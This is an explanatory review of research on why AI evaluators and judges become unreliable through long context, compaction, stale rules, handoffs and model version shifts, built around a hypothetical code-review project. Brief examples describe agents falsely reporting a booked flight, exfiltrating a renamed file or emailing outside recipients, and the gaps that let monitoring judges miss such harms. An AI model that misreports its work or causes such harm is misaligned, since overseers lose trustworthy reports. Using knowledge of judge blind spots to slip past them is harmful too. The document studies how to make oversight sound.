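# How AI evaluators lose reliability through long context, compaction and stale premises

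## What an AI evaluator is and what its context does

An AI evaluator is a language model that judges work. It may grade an exam answer, pick the better of two chatbot replies, review a change to a program, or read a record of another AI system's actions and decide whether that system finished its task. Researchers also call it an LLM judge (LLM stands for large language model), a grader, a reviewer or a verifier. The evaluator's decision is its *verdict*, which can be a pass or fail, a score or a preference. Most evaluators also write an explanation, which can be good even when the verdict is bad.

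People used to do most of this work, slowly and at some cost. According to *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026), developers now use models' verdicts to compare AI systems, to filter training data, and as the reward signal for training a model by trial and error. Errors in those verdicts can therefore carry over into models trained with them.

A language model's answers depend on its training and on its *context*, the text available to it when it answers. After weeks of work, an evaluator's context may be very long, partly out of date and partly made up of summaries. Its verdicts can then become unreliable while still reading fluently.

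### Judging from a fixed input and judging with tools

The simplest evaluator receives a packet of text and returns a verdict. You and colleagues write it as a function:

$$\hat{y} = J_{\text{LLM}}(x, C)$$

Here $x$ is the item being judged, $C$ is whatever the user supplies with it (a marking scheme, a reference answer, some examples), and $\hat{y}$ is the verdict. The judge has no evidence about the case other than $x$ and $C$.

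This form became standard after *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) tested it against human judgment. MT-Bench is a set of 80 multi-turn questions for chatbots. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, agreed with human preferences between answers more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. The judge could compare two answers, score a single answer, or grade against a reference solution. Zheng and colleagues expected single scores to shift more than comparisons if the judge model changed, which matters to anyone replacing an evaluator halfway through a job.

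A fixed packet works well for judging a chatbot's answer, because the answer is all there is to judge. It works less well for an agent, a language model that acts through tools over many steps, because the text an agent leaves behind may not match what it did. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives the example of an agent that ends its run by saying it has booked a flight, when the real outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. A short program can check this by querying the database, but a judge that reads only the message cannot.

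An *agentic judge* goes and looks. You and colleagues describe it as a loop:

$$a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s_t), \quad o_t = \Omega(a_t), \quad s_{t+1} = u(s_t, a_t, o_t), \quad \hat{y} = g(s_T)$$

The judge starts from a state $s_0$, which holds the work and any initial context. At step $t$, its policy $\pi$ picks an action $a_t$, such as opening a file or running a test. The action returns an observation $o_t$, which the update $u$ incorporates into the state. When the checking ends at step $T$, the function $g$ turns the final state into a verdict. A judge counts as agentic under this definition only if at least one of its actions obtains evidence, verifies something specific, or reassesses a judgment in light of another check. Asking the same model for an overall score five times and taking a vote does not qualify.

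Tools do not always make a judge better. In the survey's comparison on *JudgeBench* (2024), a test set of answer pairs with objective correctness labels, the best agentic judge scored 66.7% and the best judge that only reasoned scored 67.7%. But such a test gives the judge everything it needs, so the comparison provides little evidence about cases like the missing reservation.

### A reviewer on a long project

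Suppose a firm is rewriting its billing software. Coding agents write about 300 changes over six weeks, and a language model reviews each change before it is merged. The reviewer can open files and run the tests, which makes it an agentic judge. This kind of setup is ordinary.

The reviewer takes in text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Its *context window* is the most text it can process at once, including its own reply; Anthropic's *Context windows* compares this to working memory. Many current Claude models have a window of one million tokens. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* estimates that 200,000 tokens are about 500 pages, so a million would be about 2,500. At change 1, the reviewer's context holds the team's rules, the change itself and the test results. By change 100, it also holds the ninety-nine earlier changes, with every verdict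 and tool output, because each turn of a conversation stays in the window. The team could have avoided this buildup by opening a new session for each change, but it chose a single long session so that the reviewer could see how the changes fit together.

A *trajectory* is the step-by-step record of an agent's run, including its actions, tool calls and results. Developer tools now commonly offer trajectory grading, as in OpenAI's *Trace grading*. In the billing project, the reviewer reads the coding agents' trajectories as part of the work it judges. As it does so, it builds up a separate trajectory of its own, which becomes its context.

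At the start, the team's rules allow the software to retry a failed card payment up to three times. After some customers pay twice, the team lead posts a new rule at change 120 banning automatic retries. The old rule is still in the context, thousands of lines earlier. Change 131 retries a payment. If the reviewer approves it because "the rules allow three attempts", the reviewer is relying on a *stale premise*, a fact, rule or assumption that was once true and has since changed.

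At change 180 the context nears its limit, and *compaction* replaces older context with a shorter version, usually a summary that the model writes itself. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes a form that keeps recent turns word for word and summarizes only the older ones. OpenAI's version can run automatically once the token count passes a set threshold. It returns an encrypted item that is not meant for people to read, so a team that uses it cannot inspect what its reviewer carried forward. Anthropic's default prompt calls for a summary of whatever would help the model make progress on the task, "including the state, next steps, learnings etc." A coding agent needs that kind of summary, but a reviewer also needs to know which rule each approval rested on. In the billing project the summary contains the line "payment module reviewed and approved" but omits that the approval came under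 the old retry rule. A milder measure, which Anthropic calls tool-result clearing, deletes old tool outputs but keeps a record of each call. The reviewer's context would then show that it ran the tests on change 90, but not the results.

At change 210 the test tool breaks. It crashes on start-up and returns an empty report, which lists no failures because no tests ran. The reviewer writes that it found no failing tests, which is true, and approves the change.

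At change 240 the team brings in a second reviewer, a different model. The first reviewer writes it a note saying that the payment module is complete and all tests pass. This is a *handoff*, the passing of work from one agent or session to another through a written message or summary. Software makers use the word more loosely. OpenAI's *Handoffs* describes a toolkit in which the next agent sees the entire earlier conversation by default, though the developer can add a filter that removes, for example, all the tool calls. *Replacing* an evaluator means giving the judging to a different model, a program or a person, while *refreshing* it means restarting the same model with a new context.

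The survey's loop shows where each fault occurs. The retry rule is an old entry in the state $s_t$ that no later update removed. Compaction rewrites the state and loses part of it. The empty test report is a bad observation $o_t$ that the update $u$ processed as if it were good. The second reviewer's initial state $s_0$ comes from someone else's final state $s_T$. All of these faults can occur without the model itself getting worse at judging.

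You et al. found that most agentic judges in the literature keep only a short buffer of state within a single run, and few carry experience from one case to the next. So reviewers like the one in the billing project have been studied less than the coding agents they review.

### Fluent, consistent, right

An AI evaluator can write clear explanations and give consistent verdicts without being accurate. For example, the reviewer wrongly concludes that change 215, which retries a failed payment once, is safe. Its explanation is well written, names the file, cites the limit of three attempts and mentions the clean test report. The reviewer gives the same verdict when asked again.

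An evaluator can be consistent and still miss every fault. If 30 of the 300 changes contain a fault, a reviewer that passes everything is perfectly consistent and right 90% of the time, but it catches none of the faults. Measuring correctness therefore takes two numbers. *Sensitivity* is the share of good work that the evaluator passes (here 100%), and *specificity* is the share of bad work that it fails (here zero). If an evaluator states its confidence, *calibration* is how closely that confidence matches the share of its verdicts that turn out right. To see whether any of these measures changes over time, a team can keep an *anchor set*, a fixed collection of items with fixed human labels, and have the evaluator judge it again at intervals. Agreement with human labels can also be statistically misleading.

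When Zheng and colleagues swapped the order of two similar answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in 65% of cases. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised this to 77.5%, but the researchers did not make the examples their default, partly because "high consistency may not imply high accuracy".

They also listed explanations as an advantage of LLM judges, since a score with reasons is easier to interpret than a score alone. But in their own 20 trials on mathematics questions, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer 14 times. In one elementary example, it could solve the problem when asked separately, but the answers it was grading misled it. Prompting it to reason step by step reduced the failures to 6, and giving it a reference solution reduced them to 3. On the harder pairs of *JudgeBench*, a judge built on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, wrote its own reference answer and an analysis of both responses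 before deciding. It scored 56.57%, where random guessing would give about 50%.

A good explanation is weak evidence for a verdict because the model writes it from the same context that produced the verdict. A false premise in that context appears in both, so the explanation fully supports the verdict. Anything missing from the context is also missing from the explanation, and a reader can't tell from the explanation that, say, a test report was left out. Language models also write well on almost any subject, whether or not they have the facts. You et al. warn for similar reasons that a verdict may look well supported despite failures in the evidence behind it. An explanation is still useful as a list of things to check. The one for change 215, for example, cites a test report, and a person who opened that report would find it empty.

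### From "lost in the middle" to "context rot"

MT-Bench's questions and answers were short. Research on how long inputs affect language models began separately, with models that answered questions rather than judged answers. In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) gave models 2,655 real Google queries, each with 10, 20 or 30 Wikipedia passages. Exactly one passage contained the answer, and they varied its position. Accuracy was highest when that passage came at the very start or very end, and lower in between. GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 88.3% of queries correctly when it received only the right passage and 56.1% when it received no passages. With the right passage in the middle of 20 or 30, it could do worse than with none. Versions of the same models with larger context windows did no better on inputs that fit in both windows.

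The pattern had exceptions from the beginning. In a simpler test, which asked models to look up one random identifier among as many as 300, Claude-1.3 was nearly perfect at every length. *HELMET* (2024), a benchmark for long inputs, extended the position test to 128,000 tokens and found that models generally favored the most recent text. Some models still favored the beginning, but on long inputs models often did better with facts in the middle than with facts at the start. In the billing project, the notice about retries would be somewhere in the middle by change 170. These experiments make it plausible that a reviewer of that era would miss it, but they don't measure how often that would happen.

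A Hacker News user coined the phrase "context rot" in June 2025, as Willison (2025) recorded on his blog. The user used it to describe output getting worse as the context grows, especially when the context fills with distractions and dead ends, and said the Gemini 2.5 model from Google began to show this at around 100,000 tokens. The user's workaround was to write a summary, start a new instance and give it the summary. The term now covers any decline in a model's performance as its input grows, whatever the cause.

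A month later, Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) measured the effect the phrase describes. Chroma, a company that works on retrieval for AI applications, tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. It kept the task the same as it lengthened the input, whereas earlier tests had often made the task harder as well. In its main experiments, a model had to find one sentence planted among essays or papers, at eight input lengths and eleven positions. Performance fell as the input grew, and fell faster when the planted sentence was less similar in meaning to the question. Adding a single sentence that resembled the answer but did not answer the question lowered performance further. The planted sentence's position made no notable difference, although Liu and colleagues had found that position mattered on their task.

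The test closest to a reviewer's situation used chat histories. Chroma asked the models 306 questions twice, once with the full history of about 113,000 tokens and once with only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model did better on the short version. Letting models reason at length before answering, where they could, raised their scores on both versions, but a gap remained. When the planted-sentence test included similar-looking sentences, Claude models tended to answer that they could not find the information, while GPT models often gave a confident wrong answer. Confident wrong answers are more dangerous in an evaluator because nothing in the output shows that it failed.

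Chroma deliberately used simple tasks and did not explain the decline. Its study, the best-known demonstration of context rot, itself relied on an AI evaluator. GPT-4.1 marked the models' answers, and its marks on the chat-history answers agreed with human judgment more than 99% of the time.

All 18 models are now old. Anthropic reported in *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6*, from March 2026, that both models keep their recall accuracy across the full million tokens. As of November 2026, its compaction guide still gives declining response quality as a reason to keep the context small.

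## Four views on how to keep an evaluator reliable

Researchers give conflicting advice on how to get dependable verdicts from a language model. In the billing project, the team could open a new session for every change, keep the whole record available to the reviewer, let the reviewer decide what to keep, or regularly give it test changes with known answers. No author divides the field into these four views, and many researchers would probably accept parts of more than one. Some of the work below studies problem-solving agents rather than evaluators.

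### Judge each item in a fresh context

The easy way to grade many items is to run them all through one conversation. Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, asks how this affects a code reviewer that has just rejected ten submissions in a row. Those rejections contain no evidence about the eleventh submission, so they should not affect its verdict.

A judge's verdict follows $P(\text{verdict} \mid \text{item})$ in a fresh context and $P(\text{verdict} \mid \text{item}, \text{history})$ in a running conversation. When the items are unrelated, any difference between the two is bias. Using a fresh context for each item removes this bias, even if nobody knows how the history causes it. Temkit found such a shift in most of the models tested and calls a fresh context per item the simplest fix. But it costs more, because separate sessions can't reuse text the model has already processed. Temkit therefore recommends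 it mainly where a wrong verdict would have serious consequences, and next for items on which the model is unsure. For the rest, a team can shuffle its batches and balance the expected passes and fails.

Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, applies the same idea to a model that reviews its own work. People have long asked someone other than the author to check code or a manuscript, and Song uses a new session of the same model instead of a different person. The user copies the finished work into the new session, without the original request or the conversation that produced it, and asks the model to check the work's facts, consistency, fitness for use, clarity and completeness.

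Song gives several reasons to expect better reviews from a new context. The old conversation holds the reasoning behind every decision, which may lead the model to defend its work. Models also tend to rate their own output above that of people or other models, and a reviewer that doesn't know it wrote the work may do this less. The new context is also shorter, with about 5,000 tokens instead of 50,000 or more. The time between sessions makes no difference, since a model doesn't rest.

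Song has since narrowed the claim. In the revised results, a fresh session did better than a second review in the old session, but not reliably better than a single self-review. Song's later paper, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), distinguishes four kinds of independence. A reviewer can lack access to the conversation that produced the work, have no memory of earlier reviews of it, hold a role that isn't subordinate to the author's, or be a different model. Restarting the same model can't provide the last kind, so any blind spots from its training remain.

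In the billing project, a fresh reviewer with only the current rules would not have relied on the old retry limit at change 131. But it could easily miss that two changes, each harmless alone, together charge a customer twice. The team could include the earlier change in the packet only if someone already knew it mattered.

### Keep the evidence together and let the judge search it

A judge with no history may be unbiased but lack information that it can't get by reading its packet more carefully. A fixed packet may not show the state of the outside world, as with the flight reservation. You et al. add that the judge may also lack knowledge, such as current guidance on a drug's dosage. It then falls back on its prior beliefs and may mark down a valid approach because it is new.

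*AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a test built around this argument. For tasks involving files, databases and office software, it replays an agent's recorded actions to restore the environment as the agent left it. The judge can then inspect that environment with tools. Judges with tools did better than judges without them but still made many errors.

There is also a mathematical case against restarts. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, review proofs by two other groups that a single agent with all the information does at least as well as a system of agents that pass summaries. The proofs concern agents solving tasks, but the reasoning carries over to judges. Let $Y$ be whether the work is sound, $H$ the full history, and $M$ a summary written from $H$ alone. Then

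$$I(Y;M) = I(Y;H) - I(Y;H \mid M) \le I(Y;H)$$

where $I(Y;H)$, the mutual information, measures how much the history reveals about $Y$. The term $I(Y;H \mid M)$ is what the history would still reveal to someone who had read the summary. It can't be negative, so the summary is at best as informative as the history. But the proofs also assume that an agent uses a long context as well as a short one, and people who favor fresh contexts deny this.

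An evaluator can keep the evidence together without putting it all in the prompt. Some of the judges in the survey by You and colleagues store documents or reports elsewhere and reopen them when needed for a check. The strongest form of this view is that the full record should stay available and the judge should choose what to read.

Setia, Neekhra and Gupta (2026), in *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World*, designed a judge that looks for harm in the environment an agent leaves behind. In their example, an agent emails a slide deck to a group, as instructed. The trajectory looks routine, but the group includes an outside address, which a judge can discover only by looking up the membership list. A fixed program could check for one such fact, but it covers only the cases its author foresaw. For example, a program that looks for a stolen file at one location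 finds nothing when the agent saves the file under another name.

Their judge starts after the agent has finished, with a list of types of harm and a set of read-only tools. It proposes conditions that would hold if harm had occurred and queries the environment to check them. In the simplest case, it reports harm if every condition it recorded holds. If it never observed the relevant evidence, its result is "undefined", which counts as an abstention, not a pass. A similar rule might have stopped the billing reviewer from approving change 210 based on an empty test report.

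The software never gives the state judge the trajectory or the agent's closing message, because the agent under audit wrote part of that record. A separate judge reads the trajectory, and the system reports harm if either judge does. On two of the three test environments, the two judges together caught 94% of confirmed harms, while the trajectory judge alone caught 53%. Each judge detects some things the other misses. For example, the state judge can't detect an attempt that changed nothing or distinguish a deleted file from one that never existed.

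Setia and colleagues tried the more obvious design, which gives both kinds of evidence to a single judge. They advise against it because a judge with the trajectory made only about half as many tool calls. Their work therefore supports letting a judge search for evidence, but not giving everything to one judge. The paired design also raises more false alarms and costs more. The researchers would run it once over a set of test tasks to find gaps in cheaper checks, not as a live monitor.

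### Let the model manage its own context

Another view is that the model doing the work should manage its own context, because what to keep depends on what the model is doing. In *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) object to compacting at a fixed token count, which can fall in the middle of an argument. In one example, a search agent had to establish four facts to work out the answer, "Medusa mushroom". A scheduled summary dropped facts already verified, and the agent guessed "Morel Mushroom".

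In this method, the software pauses the model at intervals and shows it a short rubric. The model chooses to compress or continue, and must quote its own trajectory to justify the choice. The rubric favors compressing when the model has finished a sub-task or is nearing an answer, and continuing when it is partway through a derivation or stuck. If the model chooses to compress, it writes a summary that replaces everything after the original question. Otherwise, the software deletes the exchange about the rubric and the model continues working.

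Li and colleagues provide the rubric because, they acknowledge, models can't reliably tell unprompted when their context is rotting. Without it, some models used the compaction tool at bad moments and others didn't use it at all. They therefore claim only that a model can choose well when to compact if it has guidance.

*LLM Agents Are Latent Context Managers* (Xu, Li and Zhang, 2026) argues that a model can read its context but can't measure it. An ordinary prompt doesn't show how many tokens a tool output takes up, how old it is, or how much room is left. The paper's system, VISTA, divides the context into labeled blocks and adds a dashboard with this information. The paper calls the resulting awareness "state proprioception", after the body's sense of its own position. When the model archives a block, a short summary and an address stay in the prompt, and the system saves the original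 word for word so the model can read it back later. If the context overflows, the software disables the ordinary task tools until the model makes room.

Xu and colleagues prove that such an archive can matter a great deal. Suppose the history contains $N$ independent blocks of $k$ bits each, and the prompt has room for only $B$ bits. After compaction, the task turns out to need an exact copy of one block, chosen at random. Without a way to recover the originals,

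$$\Pr(\text{correct}) \le \frac{B}{Nk} + \frac{1}{k}$$

With 100 blocks of 1,000 bits and room for only ten, the chance of success is at most about 10%. The archive raises it to 100%, provided the instruction, the addresses and one recovered block fit in the prompt. The billing reviewer has a similar problem, because nobody knows at change 180 which old test report will matter at change 240.

Both teams tested problem-solving agents rather than evaluators. When such an agent loses a fact it needs, the task may visibly fail, but an evaluator can lose one and still return a plausible verdict. The dashboard also shows how old and how large a block is, but not whether its contents are still true. After the team lead banned retries, the old retry rule would have looked on it like any other small, old block.

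### Treat the evaluator as a measuring instrument

The remaining view is that teams should check the evaluator, however they manage its context. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) considers a company that uses an LLM judge to score its product continuously. When the average score falls, the team assumes that the product has got worse. But the judge's provider may have updated the model without notice, and the average can't show which changed. Li proposes that the judge also score an anchor set of fixed examples. Changes to the product can't affect those scores, so a shift in them points to the judge.

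Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, set out what can go wrong with the instrument. They write the score that version $v$ of a judge gives to item $x$ as

$$s_v(x) = g_v(w_v^\top z(x) + b_v)$$

Here $z(x)$ stands for the judge's assessments of the item on criteria such as soundness and novelty, $w_v$ for the weight on each criterion, and $b_v$ for the judge's overall leniency or severity. The function $g_v$ turns the result into a score. If only $b_v$ changes, the items keep their order and the team can recalibrate the old scores. If the relative weights change, some items swap places, and the team has to score them again. If $g_v$ becomes nearly flat, good and bad items get the same score, and the team should stop using the judge.

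They found this last failure in a new version of a Mistral model, which gave 93% of research proposals the same score while writing a specific explanation for each. This is the strongest argument for testing an evaluator externally, regardless of what it writes about its own work.

Zhang and Yang warn that specially constructed reference items, or anchors, may not resemble the real work and so can make these tests overstate a change. Both papers study changes to the model or its prompt, not the effects of a long session. To test the billing reviewer at change 200, the team would have to insert known items into that same session or a copy of it, because a new session would lack the accumulated context.

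### Where the views part

Some of the disagreement comes from differences between the jobs. Temkit's items are unrelated to each other, while the changes in the billing project are related. But the views also rest on different factual assumptions, which can be tested experimentally.

The best remedy depends partly on what causes the damage. If length alone makes verdicts worse, any shorter context should help, whether it comes from a restart or a summary. If earlier verdicts do the harm, a summary that lists a hundred approvals could preserve the bias while using fewer tokens. If the cause is outdated facts, a restart helps only if the new session gets the current ones. And if the summaries themselves are the problem, restarting from a summary repeats the problem.

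The four views also differ on whether an evaluator must be able to notice its own decline. Self-management requires this ability, at least with the help of a rubric or dashboard. An agentic judge needs the related ability to recognize when evidence is missing. Fresh contexts and outside tests require neither, since the team restarts or tests the evaluator regardless of what it notices.

The views also differ on how much a model loses by restarting. A model grading unrelated exam answers loses almost nothing, because every prompt includes the marking scheme anyway, but a model doing connected work can lose a lot. *Handoff Debt* (2026) describes coding agents that took over unfinished tasks with only the code, and then had to repeat tests and work out what their predecessors had intended. In *The Handoff Tax* (2026), dropping the earlier trajectory hurt when a weaker model took over from a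 stronger one, but helped when a stronger model took over from a weaker one.

Anchan and Sen treat the choice of whether to restart as a tradeoff between two losses. The "attention tax" is the extra error from working in a long context, and the "handoff tax" is the loss from passing work on through a summary. Restarting is worthwhile when it avoids more attention tax over the new agent's whole run than it adds in handoff tax. In their model, restarting never helps if accuracy doesn't fall as the context grows, because there is no attention tax to avoid.

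## Does a longer input by itself make verdicts worse?

Published measurements differ widely on how much accuracy evaluators lose as inputs get longer. Some evaluators did no better than chance on inputs of 4,000 tokens, while a newer one came close to human accuracy on inputs of about 145,000 tokens. The tests used different models, filled the input with different material and required different kinds of decision, so their results can't be compared by length alone.

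### Long documents, short answers

The most direct test gives an evaluator a long document, a question about it and two short answers to compare. In *LongRM*, Tang, Ji and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark of this kind, Long-RewardBench, for reward models, which are evaluators whose verdicts are used to train other models. They tested four reward models that write an explanation with each verdict. Two were general-purpose models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-8B, and two had extra training as judges. Each model judged two sets of answer pairs, one for questions about a single document and one for synthetic reasoning problems. Each set had 150 pairs in each of seven length bands up to 128,000 tokens.

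On inputs under 1,000 tokens, most of the four judges did well, and one specialized judge was right almost every time on the document questions. At 4,000 tokens all four scored below 50%, and none reliably got back above that on longer inputs. The 70-billion-parameter models did little better than an 8-billion-parameter one.

At 128,000 tokens, Llama-3.3-70B scored 0% on the reasoning problems, although a judge guessing between two answers would be right about half the time. Tang and colleagues report that judges often broke the required answer format on long inputs, which is a likelier cause of the zero than 150 wrong preferences in a row. If so, part of the collapse was a failure to return a usable verdict, which a team would notice the same day. The researchers also found explanations that contradicted the verdicts they came with.

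The weakness came partly from training. After Tang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B further on long examples, its average over the whole benchmark rose from 31.3% to 43.9%, slightly above Gemini 2.5 Pro's 40.9%. Random choice would average 37.5%, since the benchmark also includes rankings of three or four answers. So even the improved judge was not far above chance, but it had improved without shorter inputs.

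These models are now old. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) tested newer ones on 216 items from the same benchmark. It focuses on "decision models", fast evaluators that return a probability for each option without writing any text, and compares 14 of them with ordinary language models. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts for four configurations of ordinary models and for Kev-4B, a small decision model.

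| Judge | 4,000 tokens (59 items) | 8,000 (59) | 16,000 (48) | 32,000 (41) | 64,000 (9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6, no reasoning | 83.1 | 84.7 | 72.9 | 80.5 | 88.9 |
| GPT-5.6, with reasoning | 84.7 | 84.7 | 77.1 | 80.5 | 77.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, with reasoning | 79.7 | 71.2 | 64.6 | 73.2 | 66.7 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 72.9 | 76.3 | 75.0 | 58.5 | 55.6 |
| Kev-4B | 78.0 | 59.3 | 56.2 | 56.1 | 44.4 |

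GPT-5.6 without reasoning averages 81% and shows no steady decline as inputs get longer. Kev-4B loses 19 points between 4,000 and 8,000 tokens. Opus 5.5 loses 15 points by 16,000 tokens and then regains nine, which a simple effect of length wouldn't produce. Each length band contains different items, so some bands may be harder than others.

The samples are also small. With 59 items, the margin of error on a score near 80% is about ten points either way. At 64,000 tokens there are only nine items, so each is worth eleven points and GPT-5.6's 88.9% means eight correct answers. Kev-4B's early drop is slightly larger than chance would usually produce, but the dips in the GPT-5.6 and Opus rows at 16,000 tokens are not. Two other decision models scored zero at 64,000 tokens because their context windows held only 32,000, and Subramanian counted every rejected item as an error.

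On this evidence, a strong current evaluator loses little or no reliability up to about 32,000 tokens when it compares short answers about a long document, but a small one may lose a lot. Neither study covers inputs as long as the billing reviewer's session, which ran to hundreds of thousands of tokens.

### Long runs

When an evaluator judges a trajectory, the long text is the work under review. A longer trajectory has more steps that could contain a fault and more ways for one step to affect another, and it tends to come from a harder task. Accuracy could therefore fall with length even if the evaluator read every line equally well.

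Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeFA*, asked evaluators to find the decisive error in a failed run, meaning the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed. With GLM-5.2, their method found the exact step in 45.8% of runs of 11 to 32 steps but only 17.2% of runs of 33 to 130 steps, which was still better than the seven methods they compared it with. But the task itself gets harder as runs grow, because a random guess has a 1 in 11 chance of being right on the shortest of these runs and a 1 in 130 chance on the longest. Across runs of all lengths, the method found the exact step 52.7% of the time and came within three steps 71.7% of the time. A reviewer that only has to pass or fail a change doesn't need the exact step, so the 17.2% is a poor guide to how often its verdicts would be wrong.

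*TRAIL* (2025), an earlier benchmark, also doesn't isolate the effect of length. It contains 148 agent runs in which people marked 841 errors. In some runs, agents answer research questions (the GAIA tasks). In the others, which are much longer, an agent fixes real software (SWE-bench). Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the original judges, correctly located 55% of the errors it reported on the GAIA runs and 24% on the SWE-bench runs. The two sets differ in agent and task as well as length, so any of these could have contributed to the drop.

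However, one recent study found that a judge given long inputs was nearly as accurate as human annotators. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected 305 runs by agents operating a desktop computer. The runs average 55 steps and go up to 149, with a screenshot at each step. The judge received the whole run in a single request, about 145,000 tokens on average. For every step, it had to say which subgoal the agent was pursuing, whether that subgoal was feasible, whether the step made progress and whether it finished the subgoal. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model tested, got the final status of 94.1% of subgoals right, compared with 95.6% for human annotators.

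The same judge did badly on feasibility, scoring 61.9 against 91.6 for people on a measure that gives the "yes" and "no" labels equal weight. If input length were the cause, its judgments of completion should have suffered too, since they rest on the same screenshots. Wang and colleagues suspect that feasibility is more subjective, because a menu option may seem not to exist until someone opens the right submenu. The judge was also too generous, calling 5.1% of steps infeasible where people called 15.3% infeasible, and giving it more time to reason made it more generous still. It judged completion well despite the long input, but without a shorter version of the same runs, we can't tell whether it would have done better with less to read.

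*AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) holds length constant between good and bad work by using recordings that can serve as either. Annotators wrote pairs of closely related instructions and recorded themselves carrying out each one. A recording counts as a success when matched with its own instruction and as a failure when swapped to its partner's. Reviewers kept all 850 swapped cases but dropped 327 of the 850 matched ones because they couldn't settle doubts about them. The median item has 121 steps. In one 115-step recording, someone designs a logo and exports it correctly but draws a pentagon where the swapped instruction asks for a triangle.

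Only one of three judges did better when it could open just the screenshots it needed instead of receiving everything at once. On the harder part of the benchmark, GPT-5.5's balanced accuracy (the average of its sensitivity and specificity) was 68.6% when it read the whole run directly and 80.9% when it could search the run with tools. Qwen 3.6 27B did worse with tools, scoring 70.4% compared with 77.6% directly, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about the same both ways. If a long input were the main obstacle, all three should have done better with tools. However, the software around the tools also changes how the judge manages its context, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reading less. The overall level of the scores reflects difficulty rather than length, because Lù and colleagues built the harder part from items that three other models often got wrong.

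Evaluators with similar balanced scores can also make opposite kinds of error. Qwen, reading directly, passed 93.8% of the good runs but failed only 61.5% of the bad ones. GPT-5.5 with tools passed only 71.8% of the good runs but failed 90.0% of the bad ones. The billing team would probably prefer GPT-5.5, because a false alarm leads to a second look, while a missed fault may lead to a customer being charged twice.

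### Length, or what fills it?

Testing whether length itself does harm requires adding text without making the task harder. Two groups tried this and reached opposite conclusions. Both tested models that answer questions or solve problems, not models that judge.

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, split short problems in mathematics, general knowledge and coding into evidence and a question, and put unrelated essays between the two. To check that the model could still find the evidence, they asked it in a separate request to recite the problem word for word. At 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems exactly, but its accuracy on those problems fell by 24.2%.

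The essays might have distracted the model, so Du and colleagues replaced them with blank space, but accuracy still fell. They then masked the filler, hiding it from the model's attention while still counting its positions. The model could attend only to the evidence and the question, as in the short version, but their position numbers were up to 30,000 apart. Llama's accuracy on the multiple-choice problems fell by 21.1 points, from 62.8%, and a Mistral model's fell by 11.8 points. The researchers concluded that length alone reduces accuracy.

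One remedy is to have the model first copy out the relevant evidence, then solve the problem in a new prompt that contains only the copy. This only works if the model copies the right evidence. On school mathematics problems with about 26,000 tokens of essays added, the method raised the Mistral model's accuracy from 35.5% to 66.7%.

Stronger models lost less. With 30,000 tokens of blank space, GPT-4o lost one point on the multiple-choice problems, and Gemini 2.0 gained six on the mathematics. The recitation check also proves a little less than the paper's title suggests. It shows that a model can find the evidence when told to recite it, but not that the model uses all of it when told to solve the problem.

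Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, blames the content. A language model reads by attention, which divides a fixed total weight among the tokens in the context. Let $s$ be the evidence's score for relevance to the question, and let $r_1, \dots, r_n$ be the scores of the other tokens. The evidence then gets the fraction

$$\frac{e^{s}}{e^{s} + e^{r_1} + \dots + e^{r_n}}$$

If the evidence scores 10 and a thousand irrelevant tokens each score 0, the evidence gets 96% of the attention. Adding one near-copy that also scores 10 cuts that share to 49%. On this account, a few near-copies reduce attention to the evidence more than a thousand words about something else.

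Liu tested this by hiding a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in a context and asking for the code. The surrounding text was either neutral, such as random words or one repeated sentence, or made up of competing sentences in the same form, many about other nouns and some giving the river a different code. The context length and the position of the true sentence were the same in both cases. With neutral text, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters answered at least 96% of the questions correctly at every length from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. With competing sentences, it answered 11% to 21% correctly. Across 126,473 trials with five models, the attention left on the evidence explained 35% to 58% of the variation in the models' losses, and length explained at most 8%.

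The paper also challenges the masking experiment. Hidden filler leaves a long gap in the position numbers, and such gaps never occur in training. If masking were a fair way to test the effect of length, hiding filler should do no more harm than showing it. But for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model at 32,000 tokens, masking the neutral text lowered accuracy by 46 points, while leaving the same text visible did not lower it. Blank space was also a poor control. On multiple-choice questions, the model scored 59.1% with no filler, 57.5% with about 4,000 tokens of neutral text, and 36.0% with about 4,000 tokens of blank space.

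The objection to masking is convincing, but it doesn't account for everything Du and colleagues found. The filler in their first experiment was visible essays about startups, which don't contain competing answers to a multiple-choice question. Liu has no comparable test with visible text on reasoning problems beyond about 4,000 tokens, and accepts that length may still hurt reasoning.

Liu's own test also has a weakness. When the context gives the river several codes, nothing marks one of them as correct, so the question has no single answer and some of the model's errors are ones any careful reader would make. Sentences in the same form about other nouns, which leave the question answerable, did very little harm in the short contexts where Liu could test them separately. The experiment is therefore better evidence of harm from contradiction than from similarity. The retrieval models also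 had only 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, and only one of them was tested up to 32,000 tokens with neutral text.

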